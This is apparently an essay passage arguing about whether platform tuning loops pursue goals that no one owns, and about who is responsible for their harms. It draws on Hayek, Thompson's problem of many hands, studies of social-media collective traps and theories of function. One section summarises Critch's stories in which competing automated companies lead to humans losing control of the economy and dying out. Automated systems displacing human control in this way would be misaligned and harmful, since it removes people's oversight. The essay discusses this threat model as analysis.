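Meta's proposed settlement with the states may provide a real test, because its ban on push notifications during school hours blocks only one way of getting children to visit. If children's visits fall and then recover because Instagram starts sending more notifications at four o'clock, that would be good evidence that its tuning loop pursues visits. The settlement's cap on children's daily time can't serve as a test, because it limits the outcome directly.

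### Order without a planner

Social theorists have long known that people can produce an orderly result without planning it. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In 1776 Adam Smith described a merchant who seeks only his own gain and so promotes the public interest, "an end which was no part of his intention".

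The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how prices make this possible. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although few know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. A market even does well on the blocked-route test, because if one industry can't cut back, the price rises further and others cut back more. So a balance between supply and demand is a good candidate for a goal that no one owns.

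Hayek would not have called it a goal. He later distinguished between orders that grow spontaneously and organisations that people make, and held that only organisations have purposes of their own. In his view, a market as a whole has no purpose, although people use it for their own purposes.

Some of the order on a platform developed without a plan, such as video makers copying one another's thumbnails and political parties in several countries separately learning that attacks do well. But they were adapting to a ranking. Unlike the price of tin, which no trader sets, X's ranking depends on weights that its staff set and can quickly change if they dislike the result.

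Two other parts of the argument for markets apply poorly to platforms. Hayek thought that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers, but a platform records in one place nearly everything that happens on its site. Smith's merchant has to offer each customer something the customer would rather have than the money, but a viewer doesn't agree to each change in a ranking and usually doesn't know about it. We therefore have less reason than in a market to call the overall result unplanned or to expect it to be good for the people who produce it.

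### Many engineers, one total

Even inside a company, people can produce a total that none of them chose. Suppose a video site has five teams, which work on notifications, autoplay, search, comments and the main feed. Each launches 20 changes a year. Every change raises the team's own number and lowers viewers' average satisfaction by 0.1%, too little for an ordinary A/B test to detect. The guardrail permits a fall of 0.5%, so every change passes. After a year, satisfaction stands at

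$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$$

of its old level. Nobody proposed a fall of 9.5%, and the managers would probably have rejected one.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies the idea to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters in large organisations, and argues that many individuals are still responsible because their usual excuses fail.

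An engineer might excuse launching autoplay by saying that a colleague would have launched it a week later if she had not. But if this excuse works for her, it also works for the colleague and everyone else who would have launched it, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore asks whether her action would have been necessary for the result if no one else had been ready to cause it.

Another excuse is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. On the video site, an executive who pays five teams to raise five numbers should expect some harm that no team is tracking. She could measure the total effect of their changes by keeping 1% of users on last January's version and comparing them with everyone else. So even if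 nobody chose the 9.5% fall, the executive could have known about it.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that Thompson's problem covers. In a responsibility void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility at the video site is fragmented, because each team caused a fall of about 2% and the executives failed to check the total.

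Thompson admits that individual faults can still look small beside the damage an organisation does. He therefore recommends making named people responsible in advance for watching how the organisation works and correcting it. They need to know the organisation well and be independent of it, which is difficult because the people who know it best usually work for it. Instagram's well-being team had this problem: it knew how few teenagers used the break reminder, but to make a change it needed approval from leaders whose metrics might fall as a result.

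### When rivals would carry on

A firm may want to stop its tuning loop but expect its competitors to continue theirs. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and that walker catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. If someone wants to keep one member from going to the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that member alone.

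Critch's main concern is competition between automated companies. In one of his stories software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate too. All three end with humans losing control of the economy and dying out, because companies that automate less fall behind. He describes the competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the process on course, but he declines to call the process an agent because he thinks this would confuse more than it would help.

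Critch thinks we can explain such an outcome by what the companies did or by the pressure they were under, much as both chemistry and biology can describe a human body. The first explanation suggests changing what the companies want, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, adds that the structure of a market, such as whether it contains monopolies, can explain more than the conduct of particular firms.

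Social media partly fits this account. Once TikTok began to take viewing time from Instagram, even an executive with no interest in viewing time for its own sake had a reason to win it back. If Instagram had given up that time, TikTok might have taken it, and teenagers might have spent just as long on their phones. In that case, no firm could have reduced the total by acting alone.

However, competition leaves large firms some choice. Facebook and Instagram users respond little to the number of ads, so Meta can apparently make its apps somewhat worse without losing many of them. Turning on the break reminder for new 13-year-olds could hardly have threatened the company's survival.

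#### A trap for the users

Users can also be stuck in something that none of them wants. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to turn off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

Each student made a series of choices that revealed the lowest payment she would accept. A computer then set an offer, and she could be invited to take part only if she had accepted a lower amount. Overstating her minimum could not raise the payment, but it could lose her a deal she wanted.

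The researchers first asked each student about leaving alone, then about leaving when all the other participating students at her university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would turn off every participating student's account, including her own. They told the students they would carry out one of the two large-scale versions if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

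| Choice | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leave when others have been asked to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Turn off everyone's account | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The students wanted to be paid to leave a platform on their own, but on average they would have paid to have everyone leave. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid something for everyone to leave, as would 46% of Instagram users.

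The researchers' model explains how both answers can be rational. Let $u(1)$ be the value of using TikTok while others use it, $u(0)$ the value of not using it while others do, and zero the value of a campus without TikTok. The answers then give

$$u(1) - u(0) = 55, \qquad u(1) = -24, \qquad \text{so } u(0) = -79$$

Using TikTok is worse for the average student than a campus without it, but being left out is worse still. (These figures are rough, because the third choice would not have removed every user.)

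In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would also have paid for others to stop using it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can enjoy even if their friends don't use them, and found no trap. Only 5% of respondents preferred a world without map apps.

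The dollar figures may not apply to most users. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% still said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Answers about TikTok also depend on the question. Only 33% of its users said they preferred a world without it, far fewer than would have paid for a four-week break across their campus.

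It may be that no student has the goal of getting everyone to use the app. Each may only want not to be left out, and together they keep one another on it. But the companies that own the apps want many users. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a producer gains from making life worse for people without its product. One of their examples is the green bubble that marks an Android user's messages on an iPhone. So a trap that no user planned can serve a company's goal, and the company may have helped build it.

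Closing one app might also strengthen the others. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed US ban on TikTok, which would make everyone leave, with a single person leaving. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban. The ban resembles Critch's process because users would move to other apps together and a different company would supply the feed.

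### Can selection create a purpose?

Zebras have stripes partly because stripes deter biting flies. Natural selection can thus produce something like a purpose that no one intended. A/B tests also keep some features and discard others, so a feature might have a purpose of this kind.

Three philosophers' theories of function are relevant here. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that it is, roughly, the effect for which earlier copies of the thing were reproduced. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, does not require copying. On his account, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or to last longer, than others in its population. For example, if a baby learns that a piercing cry brings its father, the cry then has the function of attracting him.

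Suppose autoplay won its A/B test because it raised minutes watched. On Wright's and Garson's accounts, raising minutes watched is its function, whatever its designers intended. If autoplay did so by making it hard to stop watching, that is arguably part of its function too, even if nobody intended that.

These theories also separate functions from side effects and allow for a feature to fail at its function. Autoplay drains batteries, but that isn't why the company kept it. If viewers get used to autoplay and it stops raising minutes watched, it no longer performs its function, even though the next video still starts on time. A change that won its test by luck never had the function of raising the metric, although its engineers may think it did.

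A common objection is that such theories imply that functions are everywhere. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness isn't for withstanding erosion. Garson replies that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and rocks on a beach don't affect each other this way. But critics imagined rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain, which led him to revise his theory. Bourrat (2021) considers Garson's choice of definition for a population arbitrary, and would rather accept that rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Competing versions of a feature fit Garson's idea better than rocks on a beach do, since launching one version usually removes another.

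The theories give less support to the claim that the purpose belongs to no one. Millikan also allows derived functions, which a thing gets from the function its producer performs by making it. A new feature has no earlier copies, so on her account it would get its function from the tuning process, which people set up to raise the metric. In this respect, A/B testing is more like dog breeding than natural selection, because the breeder of a sheepdog chose to breed dogs that herd, even though she may not know which genes make them do it.

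Garson could reply that a function depends on the history of selection, not on what anyone wants now, so autoplay might keep the function of raising minutes after a new chief executive stops caring about them. This seems right, but having a function isn't enough to have a goal. Stripes don't switch to another way of deterring flies when the flies stop avoiding them, and autoplay doesn't switch to another way of raising minutes. Only the loop that replaces failed features could pass the blocked-route test, and people chose what that loop selects for.

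The idea of selection without anyone's purpose behind it is therefore most convincing as an explanation of the means. Managers asked for more minutes of use, and the site then adopted whatever produced them in tests, including methods that no manager would have suggested.

### Can a firm disown a loop it could stop?

The main objection to calling the goal no one's is that a firm can switch off its tuning loop or have it optimize a different metric. A firm that knows what the loop is doing and lets it continue seems to have accepted the result.

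The objection is sound for the metric itself. A company can't plausibly call minutes an unowned goal when it chose them, keeps launching changes that raise them and could choose a different metric tomorrow. The objection is weaker for by-products, because the power to stop something can make a firm responsible for it without making it the firm's goal. A landlord who could evict a noisy tenant, and doesn't, is partly responsible for the noise without having aimed at it.

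Some philosophers doubt that anyone has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. If a machine works as its manual describes, we blame the operator, and if it doesn't, we blame the manufacturer. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so this division can fail. In one of his examples, an elevator that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody may have enough control to be justly held responsible.

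Matthias's argument works better for a single recommendation than for a platform's direction. Perhaps nobody at YouTube could have predicted that a particular viewer would see a particular video, but the company counts total viewing time and can see within weeks whether it is rising. A fairer comparison would be an elevator company that received every passenger's waiting time each morning, noticed that waits on the 34th floor were getting longer and left the software alone. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the risks.

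Some later philosophers have extended the argument and others have rejected it. Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for a war crime. John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots could leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that there is no special gap in responsibility, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough for new technology. Others want designers to build systems so that identifiable people keep meaningful control of them, which is close to Thompson's proposal for organisations.

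If an outcome really was no one's goal, that would matter for offences that require intention, and it should protect an engineer who made one small change from being blamed for the whole outcome. It would not cancel a duty to pay for the damage. Thompson notes that we can fine an organisation whether or not it counts as a moral agent, and the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent without having to find that they aimed to cause harm.

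The defence also weakens over time. In the year that satisfaction fell by 9.5%, the video site's managers could honestly say that nobody had chosen the fall, though they should have been checking for it. Suppose an analyst then shows them the comparison with last January's version, and they renew the same targets for the five teams. They may still not want viewers to be less satisfied, but the next year's fall will follow from a decision they made knowing what the targets do.
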